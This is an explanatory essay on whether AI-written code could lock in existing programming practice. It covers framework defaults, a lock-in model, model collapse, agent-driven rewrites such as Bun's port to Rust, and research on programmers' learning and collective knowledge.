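Django programmers are a special case because htmx lets the server send finished pieces of a page, which suits the way Django works. Their answers show that a newer tool can still grow quickly if it fits what people already use, even with React as a common default, but not that a general alternative to React would do as well.

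Coding agents' work looks more favourable to React. Amplifying sampled agents' pull requests over three weeks in August 2026 and looked for signs of 21 frameworks. Next.js accounted for 19 per cent of the pull requests Amplifying could classify and React for 16 per cent. Next.js is built on React, so together they make up 35 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Vue and 3 per cent for Angular. But only 6.8 per cent of the sample showed signs of any framework, and agents working in an existing project mostly follow its earlier choices. Many of these projects probably used React because a person had chosen it years before.

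InfoQ's *State of JavaScript 2025* (2026) reports that the annual survey of JavaScript programmers shows the field has stabilised after years of rapid change, with clear winners among its tools and frameworks. Models' default choices could have caused this, but the field could also have matured without them. React was well ahead before assistants existed, and its many components and experienced programmers are a good reason to keep using it. AI may reinforce that advantage, because assistants also tend to write more reliable code for frameworks with familiar conventions. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (Ahmed and Deshpande, 2026) found this in a comparison of ten frameworks for building AI agents.

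Usage shares cannot separate these causes, because they combine projects where a person asked for React with projects where a model chose it. A better test would be for the maker of a popular coding agent to switch its default from React to another framework. If most new projects whose owners had named no framework then used the new default, that would show how much of React's lead depends on the model's choice.

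## Could model-written code lock in today's practice?

React's lead could last because people keep preferring it, or because switching has become difficult. Economists call the second case lock-in, where an option stays dominant because it is already dominant, even when its users would prefer another. Whether models can cause lock-in depends largely on how much code they write and how strongly they favour what is already common.

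### What lock-in requires

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose half initially prefer technology A by 10 points, half prefer B by 10 points, and each existing user adds one point to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth at random. Once A leads by more than 10 users, even adopters who initially preferred B choose A, and the lead can only grow. The paper shows that the winner need not be the better technology.

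The benefits of using a technology can grow as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. Programming languages gain libraries and experienced programmers as they spread. Gu and colleagues found that models write more reliable code in popular languages, which gives those languages a further advantage.

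The usual example of lock-in is QWERTY, the standard layout of English keyboards. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. In his account, this is why QWERTY survived even after August Dvorak patented a better layout in 1936. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite found Dvorak's layout to be 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster, which may be too little to justify retraining.

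Part of this dispute is about how much the theory claims. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future, since some things are durable, but objects to the stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate. An article on the legal website FindLaw says the stronger claim holds only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching to it doesn't cost much. Under this definition, an old program isn't locked in if modernising it would cost more than the change is worth, because keeping it is the sensible choice.

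The two Go loops fit the theory poorly. A programmer who prefers `for i := range n` can write it today, and it works just as well no matter how few other people use it. Models could keep the older loop common only because they write it by default and programmers don't care enough to change it. A framework such as React fits better, because part of its value comes from other people's components and experience.

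### A model of the loop

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Let x be an old idiom's share of a training corpus, s the share of new code that models write, and h the old idiom's share in the code that people write. Developers train each new generation of models on the code written since the last one. The old idiom's share of the next corpus is then

next x = (1 − s)h + s·g(x)

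where g(x) is how often a model writes the old idiom after training on a corpus in which its share is x.

If models only copy frequencies, g(x) equals x, and the formula becomes

next x − h = s(x − h)

In each round, the gap between the corpus and human practice shrinks to a fraction s of its previous size. Models that copy therefore add no drift of their own. They delay the change, for a long time if s is close to 1, but the corpus eventually matches human practice.

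Now suppose that sharpening squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does at a single choice:

g(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

When the old idiom has 95 per cent of the corpus, its odds are 19 to 1. Squaring makes them 361 to 1, so the model writes it 99.7 per cent of the time. The table starts from that point and assumes that people have mostly stopped using the old idiom (h = 0.3).

| Old idiom's share of the corpus | Copying, s = 0.5 | Copying, s = 0.9 | Squared odds, s = 0.5 | Squared odds, s = 0.9 |
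|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After 1 round | 62.5% | 88.5% | 64.9% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 32.0% | 68.4% | 25.3% | 92.4% |
| After 10 rounds | 30.1% | 52.7% | 17.0% | 92.4% |
| Eventually | 30% | 30% | 17% | 92% |

With squared odds and s at 0.5, the old idiom's share after the first step is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.997, or 0.649. The next shares are 0.537 and 0.436. Once the share drops below half, squaring lowers it instead of raising it, and it settles at 17 per cent, well below the idiom's 30 per cent share in human code. So sharpening favours whichever form is more common, and it can speed up a change already under way.

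With s at 0.9, human code makes up too little of the corpus to bring the old idiom below half. With s at 0.75, the effects of model and human code can cancel out. If the old idiom has 75 per cent of the corpus, models write it 90 per cent of the time, 15 points above its current share. Since models write three quarters of the code, they raise that share by 11.25 points. Humans write the old idiom 30 per cent of the time, 45 points below its current share, but they write only a quarter of the code, so they lower the share by the same 11.25 points. The old idiom therefore stays at 75 per cent. When s is below about 0.73, human code has the stronger effect at every share above one half, so the old idiom always loses its majority.

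Above the threshold, the result depends on the starting point. With s at 0.9, an old idiom that starts at 95 per cent of the corpus falls only to 92 per cent, but one that starts at 50 per cent falls to 3 per cent, even though people's preferences and the models are the same in both cases. Arthur described this dependence on history, and in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, he pointed out that small events in such a process do not always average out.

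The threshold is very sensitive to the strength of the sharpening.

| How the model treats the corpus odds | Share of model-written code that keeps the old idiom in the majority |
|---|---|
| Copies them | No share below 100% |
| Raises them to the power 1.2 | About 92% |
| Squares them | About 73% |
| Always writes the more common form | About 29% |

Nobody has published a measurement of this power for idioms, and the estimates of typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* are consistent with anything from almost no sharpening to a great deal. Models also imitate the surrounding code, so the loop applies mainly where neither the file nor the prompt suggests a style.

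The assumption that h stays fixed may be too optimistic, because people also learn from the code they read. If reading so much old-style code kept h at 0.6, then with s at only 0.5 and squared odds, the old idiom would settle at 75 per cent of the corpus. Models would then be exaggerating people's preference rather than locking in the old idiom, since most people would still be choosing it.

### How much code do models write?

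Estimates of s come from classifiers, surveys and company statements. Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to compare countries. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's latest figures and a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a JetBrains survey. The older company figures are from *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).

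| Code covered | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Python functions on GitHub, United States | End of 2024 | 30% |
| The same, Germany | End of 2024 | 24% |
| The same, China | End of 2024 | 12% |
| Code that Sonar's respondents committed or contributed | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI "significantly assisted" |
| New code, according to JetBrains' survey | 2026 | 47% |
| New code at Google | October 2024 | Over 25% |
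| The same | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| The same | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code at Anthropic, according to its chief executive | September 2025 | 70 to 90% |

The trend is clearly upwards, but these figures measure different things. Sonar's 1,149 respondents estimated their own use, while Google counts code that its engineers approved. According to EconoTimes, no one has yet measured the share for the whole industry.

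Counting traces of AI in public projects gives only a minimum estimate of its use. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' accounts, messages and configuration files. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 3.3 per cent of them, because most carried a person's name and mentioned Claude only in the message. Many other agents leave no trace in commits. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent in a separate count of pull requests but almost absent from the commits.

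The loop depends on the share of model-written code in the training corpus, which could differ greatly from the share in new code. Much of Google's code is private, so it is unlikely to reach other companies' models. Model developers also remove duplicates, give some sources more weight and keep code from earlier years. Google's 75 per cent is just above the threshold for squared odds and the two survey figures are well below it, but these comparisons are little help in judging the risk because the strength of sharpening and the make-up of the corpora are not public.

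### When models learn from models

In the extreme case, s is 1 and no human code enters the corpus. Researchers have tested this by training each new model on the previous model's output. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained this way gradually lose information about the original data. In this process, called model collapse, rare patterns are among the first to disappear.

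Rare idioms can disappear even when models copy frequencies as well as they can. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on model output as a random walk, in which small sampling errors add up. If 1 per cent of programs use an idiom and the next corpus contains only 100 programs, the chance that none of them uses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The next model then has no examples to learn from. Real corpora are vastly larger, so chance alone would remove only extremely rare idioms. A bias towards common idioms speeds up the loss, and new idioms are at risk because they start out rare.

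Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers can keep their old data. In their experiments, each new model learned from the original human data plus the output of all the earlier models. This effectively prevented collapse in several kinds of model, including language models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes research that found adding new human data in each round also works.

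For idioms, however, the choice of which human data to keep matters a great deal. Suppose that 30 per cent of every corpus is a permanent archive of early human code in which the old idiom has a 95 per cent share, and that models write half of the rest. With squared odds and h at 0.3, the old idiom settles at 67 per cent of the corpus, compared with 17 per cent without the archive. Keeping recent human code instead would also protect variety, but without preserving the head start of old practice.

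Two tests on code found the same kind of decline. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a code model was repeatedly trained on its own output, its perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, rose from one generation to the next. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger test of four small models over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. The fixed filters required a program either to compile or to be long enough without excessive repetition. The self-filters used the model's own assessment of its programs. The table shows Pass@1 on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

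| Model | Before | After 5 rounds, no filter | Best fixed filter | Best self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every version got much worse. For Qwen, requiring programs to compile raised the runnable share of accepted programs from 33 to 90 per cent, but accuracy still fell by almost three quarters. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, because in one case the model's approval of its own programs rose while their correctness fell. Their table gives this only limited support, since self-filters did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On a second set of problems, some filters did worse than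 no filter.

None of these filters checked whether a program gave the right answer. The models were also very small by current standards and saw no new human code, so the experiment shows something close to a worst case. Because it measured correctness rather than style, counting old and new idioms in each round's programs would test the lock-in argument more directly.

### Fewer public questions and answers

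Training corpora also contain public discussions about code, and programmers now have fewer of these. They post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programming, than they did before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* describes the wider pattern as AI replacing direct contact with the people who produce the knowledge, such as a library's maintainers.

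This loss affects new practice more than old. The site already has many answers about older libraries, often with later comments explaining that a method is out of date. For a library released this year, a public thread would have recorded which errors people met and which fixes worked. When a programmer solves the problem in a private session with an agent, other people cannot read the exchange, and other companies cannot train their models on it.

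Models can still learn from other sources. A fix usually ends up in code, which may be public even if the conversation was not. Maintainers still publish documentation and bug reports, and an agent can learn from its own failed attempts at running a program. But none of these fully replaces an experienced person's explanation of why the newer approach is better, which a model needs if both approaches pass the tests.

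### What can break the loop?

Developers can train only on programs that pass their tests. This filtering can stop bad code from accumulating, but if an old and a new idiom both always pass, it leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as a reward for passing tests does. It helps the new idiom when the old one fails, for instance because a library has removed an old function.

Modernising public code acts directly on x. Go's modernisers already do this for individual projects. In the loop with squared odds and s at 0.9, the old idiom stays at 92 per cent if nobody intervenes. Converting one in eight of its remaining uses each round would eventually bring it below half, after which sharpening would favour the new idiom. Such a campaign does not have to update every old program, but it must continue for many rounds, and in most languages nobody has the job of running it.

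Documentation that an agent reads during its work changes g instead. If a project's instructions lead the model to write the new idiom in one in eight of the places where it would have written the old one, the old idiom again eventually loses its majority. The agents that learned Cangjie from its manual show that a model can follow documentation for something that barely appears in its corpus. But somebody has to supply the instructions or the agent has to look for them, and little prompts it to look if the old form works.

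These remedies could reinforce one another if later models learn from the modernised code, as the Go team hopes. A poor choice could spread quickly in the same way if a tool's maintainers recommend it.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Rewriting a whole program in another language used to be so expensive that companies rarely tried. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, is now a clear counterexample. Jarred Sumner started writing it in 2021 in Zig, a young language that gives programmers direct control over memory. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and more than 22 million downloads a month.

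*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory. The program sometimes used memory after releasing it, released it twice, or never released it. In Zig, Bun's original language, programmers must write the clean-up code wherever it is needed. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and adds much of the clean-up automatically. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one by one.

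Sumner instead used an early version of Claude Fable 5. After three hours of discussion, the model wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. It tried the guide on three files and then translated all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons the changes were wrong. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being translated. When the full tests first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 did.

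The port took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 worth of tokens at list prices. It introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the expression from release builds. One such expression did necessary work, and dropping it broke a feature that updates web pages during development.

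In return, the new version fixed 128 bugs. Memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609 in a test that built the same project 2,000 times. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model. But the before-and-after figures are specific, and Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

The port changed the language more than the design. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, so that his team would still recognise it. About 4 per cent of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler cannot make some of its usual guarantees. The team plans to gradually make the code more like typical Rust. A cheap port can therefore carry old patterns into a new language, where later models may learn from them.

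### Cheap rewrites elsewhere

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that this took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, Stephen Toub, did most of the work with a team's support. The project used about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that it would once have taken a team a year or two. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

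The GitHub team moved the code in 128 pull requests rather than in a single large switch, and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how another Microsoft team moved that product from Python to Rust while people were using it.

Engineer's Codex also lists companies that are leaving popular frameworks. Shopify is replacing React Native with separate apps in Swift and Kotlin, and Discord is leaving React Native too. React Native lets one codebase serve both iPhones and Android phones. This was attractive partly because writing everything twice was expensive, but agents have made doing so much cheaper. These moves are evidence that React and related frameworks have not locked in their users, at least among companies that can pay for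 a rewrite.

Anthropic says that migrating a million lines of code used to take about four years and cost $3 million to $4 million, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic and GitHub both sell coding agents, and companies are more likely to publicise successful rewrites than abandoned ones. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Without good tests, though, an agent can easily miss behaviour that users rely on but nobody wrote down.

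Even so, switching has clearly become easier, which weakens lock-in wherever one team can move by itself. Bun's users, for example, mostly didn't need to know which language it was written in. Easier rewrites help much less with file formats, naming conventions and public interfaces, because the value of each depends on other people using the same one.

Bun, GitHub and Copilot Cowork all moved to Rust, which no model in Twist and colleagues' tests used for its initial project code, so their engineers were not just accepting the models' default. But Rust was already well established, with far more public code than Zig. Sumner had originally taken a risk on Zig after reading its one-page reference. Teams can now take that kind of risk more easily, because they could leave within weeks if the language disappoints. The same ease of leaving means a young language can quickly lose one of its best-known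 projects.

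## Do programmers keep the understanding that new practice grows from?

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the most important thing programmers produce is the understanding they build up while working on a program, which he called a theory, rather than the program's text. Agents have made the text easy to replace. If Naur is right, a team can own working code that a model wrote and still lack the understanding it needs to improve the code, or to see that the language itself could be better.

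### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it takes the form it does, and can see how to fit in a change that nobody planned for. *Holding A Theory*, in codepoetics, describes its writer's initial misreading of Naur, which was that the program itself embodies the theory, whereas Naur placed it only in programmers' minds.

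Naur's kind of theory concerns one particular program, such as a company's payroll system, and he held that nobody could fully write it down. Theory in computer science consists of general results, such as OpenAI's 2026 proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Anyone can copy such results, and a proof checker can confirm them. Models can therefore advance computer science theory while programmers lose their theories of the programs they work on.

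His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several cases it proposed patches instead of using facilities that the notes discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

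Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought documentation alone could never restore the theory, and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

Following that advice used to take a lot of work, and agents have made it much easier. But starting again was meant to let the new team build its own theory by doing the work. If an agent does the work, the team may end up with a new program and no theory of it. When Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust, he avoided this by asking for code that closely followed the Zig version, so that the team would still recognise it.

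Naur's evidence was a few cases from large projects. He argued separately that the theory can't be written down, because extending a program well requires seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no set of rules captures such resemblances. This is a good argument against relying on manuals but a weaker one against language models, which also pick up resemblances without following explicit rules. An agent might hold something like a theory while it works on a program, but it would lose most of that theory at the end of the session unless it left notes, and the compiler case suggests that even good notes can leave out much of the theory.

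### From awkward code to new idioms

Programmers need a theory of their own program to maintain it, but new idioms and languages need people who notice the same awkwardness in many programs. For example, Go programmers spent years writing pairs of `if` statements to keep a number within limits before the language gained `min` and `max`.

The argument that AI will erode new practice starts from how programmers come to invent it. People who write code by hand keep running into the same awkward spots. Some work out the cause, and a few propose a function, library or language that removes it. When agents write the code, nobody has to type the clumsy version, so fewer people notice that it is clumsy and fewer suggest anything better. Practice could then stand still even if models can learn new forms from documentation, because nobody would be inventing them.

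The usual reply is that people move to design and specification, where they notice different problems. Someone who specifies programs all day may find that two parts of a company mean different things by "customer", or that a common kind of requirement is hard to state precisely. New practice would then appear more in how people specify and check programs than in how they write loops.

Interviews with junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) give this some support. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked colleagues about syntax, implementation or the choice of library, because AI answered those questions. They still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Attention does seem to shift to higher-level questions, but experienced programmers had also learned from the earlier questions which problems newcomers kept running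 into.

People can also notice problems without typing the code themselves. Sumner left Zig largely because of a long list of bugs with similar causes. Much of the extra work that Wu and colleagues' agents did in OCaml was correcting errors, and a language designer could read the records of such sessions to see which rules cause trouble. But someone has to read them, and an agent's difficulties may differ from a person's. Valim's worry about language communities also applies here, because a solution that stays inside one team's code doesn't help anyone else.

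The most direct test would compare how many language changes and new libraries come from programmers who mostly use agents with how many come from those who mostly write code by hand. Experiments so far have tested an earlier step, which is whether people understand a new tool as well when AI helps them use it.

### Learning a library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly split 52 programmers into two equal groups and had them learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at overlapping times. None had used it before. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

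They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones. One group could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It was worth 27 points and covered concepts, reading code and finding errors.

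The group with AI scored about 50 per cent and the group without it about 65 per cent. The gap was 4.15 points, or 15 per cent of the total, although the paper reports 17 per cent. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

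The groups differed most on questions about finding errors. People without AI encountered more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. This fits the erosion argument, since programmers find out what is awkward about a library partly by running into errors.

Scores varied much more with how people used the assistant than with whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six groups.

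| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
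| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, weighted by group size, which is slightly more than people without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33 per cent. This suggests the assistant did no harm to people who used it to understand the code. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able programmers.

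Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned people's use of Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes programmers slower and less intelligent. The paper doesn't prove lasting harm, because participants took the quiz straight after a single session. The quiz also didn't test writing code. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, because some participants spent minutes working out what to ask the chat assistant, and that effort probably helped them learn.

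Other research supports this, but not conclusively. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find better work with AI but equal or lower ability afterwards without it, and that the result depends heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning but are small, while usage data from AI products cover many people but do not record what they could do without AI.

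Developers' accounts are mixed. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents said they used AI to learn new technologies, and participants valued it for finding alternatives they would otherwise have had to research one by one. But many respondents also found new technologies harder to understand this way. Both could be true if AI introduces people to more tools but leaves them knowing less about each. Daniotti and colleagues found that programmers took up slightly more new libraries when they used AI more, which is consistent with AI introducing people to more tools.

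### When a whole community learns less

If each programmer learns a little less, the community's shared knowledge may shrink by more than the sum of these losses, because people learn from one another. Economists have begun to model this effect, which they call "knowledge collapse" and which, unlike model collapse, concerns what people know.

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated 25 people who repeatedly choose whether to learn something in full, learn it more easily through AI, or not learn at all. A bell-shaped curve represents all there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the edges. People who learn in full draw a point from anywhere on the curve, while those who use AI draw only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than 40 per cent of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate of the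 curve based on the latest 100 points drawn.

People earn more when their point moves the public estimate closer to the truth. Neglected knowledge therefore becomes more valuable, and people who see this can go back to learning in full. Even so, the cheaper AI was, the further public knowledge was from the truth after nine generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than learning in full, 0.22 when it was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

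In the simulation, the loss kept growing only when each new generation assumed that current public knowledge was all there was. Without new generations doing this, some rare knowledge was still lost, but the loss did not steadily worsen. The equivalent in programming would be a generation that learned entirely through agents and never saw a language or pattern outside the models' defaults. But the simulation assumes that AI cannot reach rare knowledge at all, which is too strict for agents that can learn a rare language from its manual.

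*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models why people make the effort to learn. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug learns how to fix one system, and may also learn something that would help others if the engineer wrote it up. The engineer's reward comes almost entirely from the fix. AI can now supply that fix, so the engineer makes less effort to learn and the general lesson is lost.

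In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes from X to X′ in each period according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

where E is what everyone's efforts add and D measures how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. If X is 4, E is 1 and D is 0.05, then 1/X′ is 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If AI halves E, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period, and it would eventually settle at 2.9 if effort fell no further. But effort does fall further, because learning about one's own situation pays less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

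Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when extra effort brings a smaller return. With an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in that return cuts effort by about a third, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but never eliminates it.

If the elasticity is above 4, the stock of knowledge can collapse to zero. When the stock is already very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, so the stock recovers. A community with an elasticity above 4 can still keep its knowledge if it starts with plenty and the AI is not too accurate. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold,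 the community's knowledge collapses however much it had at the start.

Nobody knows whether the elasticity for programmers is above or below 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper does not estimate it. They also object that people may put the effort they save into harder problems that add to general knowledge, and that the mechanism fails if they do so systematically. The decline of Stack Overflow fits the model, but some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company sites.

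The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption fits theoretical computer science poorly, since AI now produces public proofs there. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI creates some general knowledge by itself. In that version, the stock of general knowledge can still fall a long way, but it no longer reaches zero.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so no older person can teach a younger one. This omission is serious for programming, because Naur thought newcomers acquire a program's theory mainly by working closely with people who already have it. The objection also suggests a risk that real teams will come to resemble the model more closely if companies hire fewer beginners, or if beginners ask their seniors fewer questions.

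People can also switch from copying to learning for themselves when copying fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a model of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run because too few people keep learning for themselves. The paradox disappears if people make this switch whenever a copied answer fails. Tests give programmers an unusually clear signal of failure, but it prompts learning only if a person deals with it, and a coding agent usually reads the error and tries again by itself.

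The number of AI systems that people learn from may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing specialised systems, each trained on one topic or community, with a single global system makes people's beliefs less accurate about at least one thing. Programmers who all rely on a few general models are closer to the case of a single global system.

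Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the first Acemoglu model, suggests deliberately limiting the accuracy of AI advice. Few programmers would accept an assistant made less accurate on purpose. The summary's more practical point is that AI does less damage where learning is "sticky", for example in professions with compulsory training, because people there cannot reduce their learning effort as much.

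### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have started to help people retain what they learn in this way. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that, by August 2026, work done almost entirely by AI and comparable to papers at major conferences was becoming more common. A checked proof can be correct even if no person understands it, so the field now faces a version of Naur's problem.

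For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors optional AI feedback on their papers' mathematical rigour, and STOC's *General Information* announced an extra day of discussion called "Can AI do Theory?". In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

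The rules have not reduced the number of papers. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. A video is also a limited test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI prepared. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can also answer unexpected questions. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal that comes closer to testing this. A group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and examine how well the candidate understands them.

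### Does code still need to make sense to people?

The effort to preserve understanding may be unnecessary if people stop reading code. Seemann, who favours strict type systems for model-written code, has asked whether code quality would still matter then. Much of the standard advice on code quality reflects the limits of human memory and attention. Short functions and descriptive names help because readers can hold only so much in mind. Duplicated code is risky because a person who changes one copy may miss the others, but a model that reliably found every copy could change them all.

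Seemann thinks structure could still matter in code that only models read, because poorly structured code could be harder to change and so take more tokens and time. But the rules for good structure might differ from ours, and models would have to work them out from their own experience. Seemann says he doesn't know whether this will happen. He mainly worries that models could run into trouble with code so far from human habits that people could not help.

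Some features that make code easier for people clearly help current models too, so readable code probably benefits both. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better at Brainfuck when it could generate the code from Python, which has the names and reusable parts that people also value. This advantage may come partly from training on human code, so it does not show what a model trained differently would need.

In a talk that Willison (2026) describes, Geoffrey Litt said that people should understand what an agent builds so that they can help shape it. Without "a rich set of concepts", they cannot think fluently about what to do next. This argument would hold even if models never needed help with code. Someone whose understanding of a program no longer matches how it works can still approve or reject an agent's suggestions, but will have few good suggestions of their own.

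This is close to Naur's view that a programmer who has the theory of a program can respond constructively to new demands. Litt's standard is easier to meet because it requires only enough understanding to contribute, and the person need not have written the code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result scored highest, and took only four and a half minutes longer than those who handed over everything.
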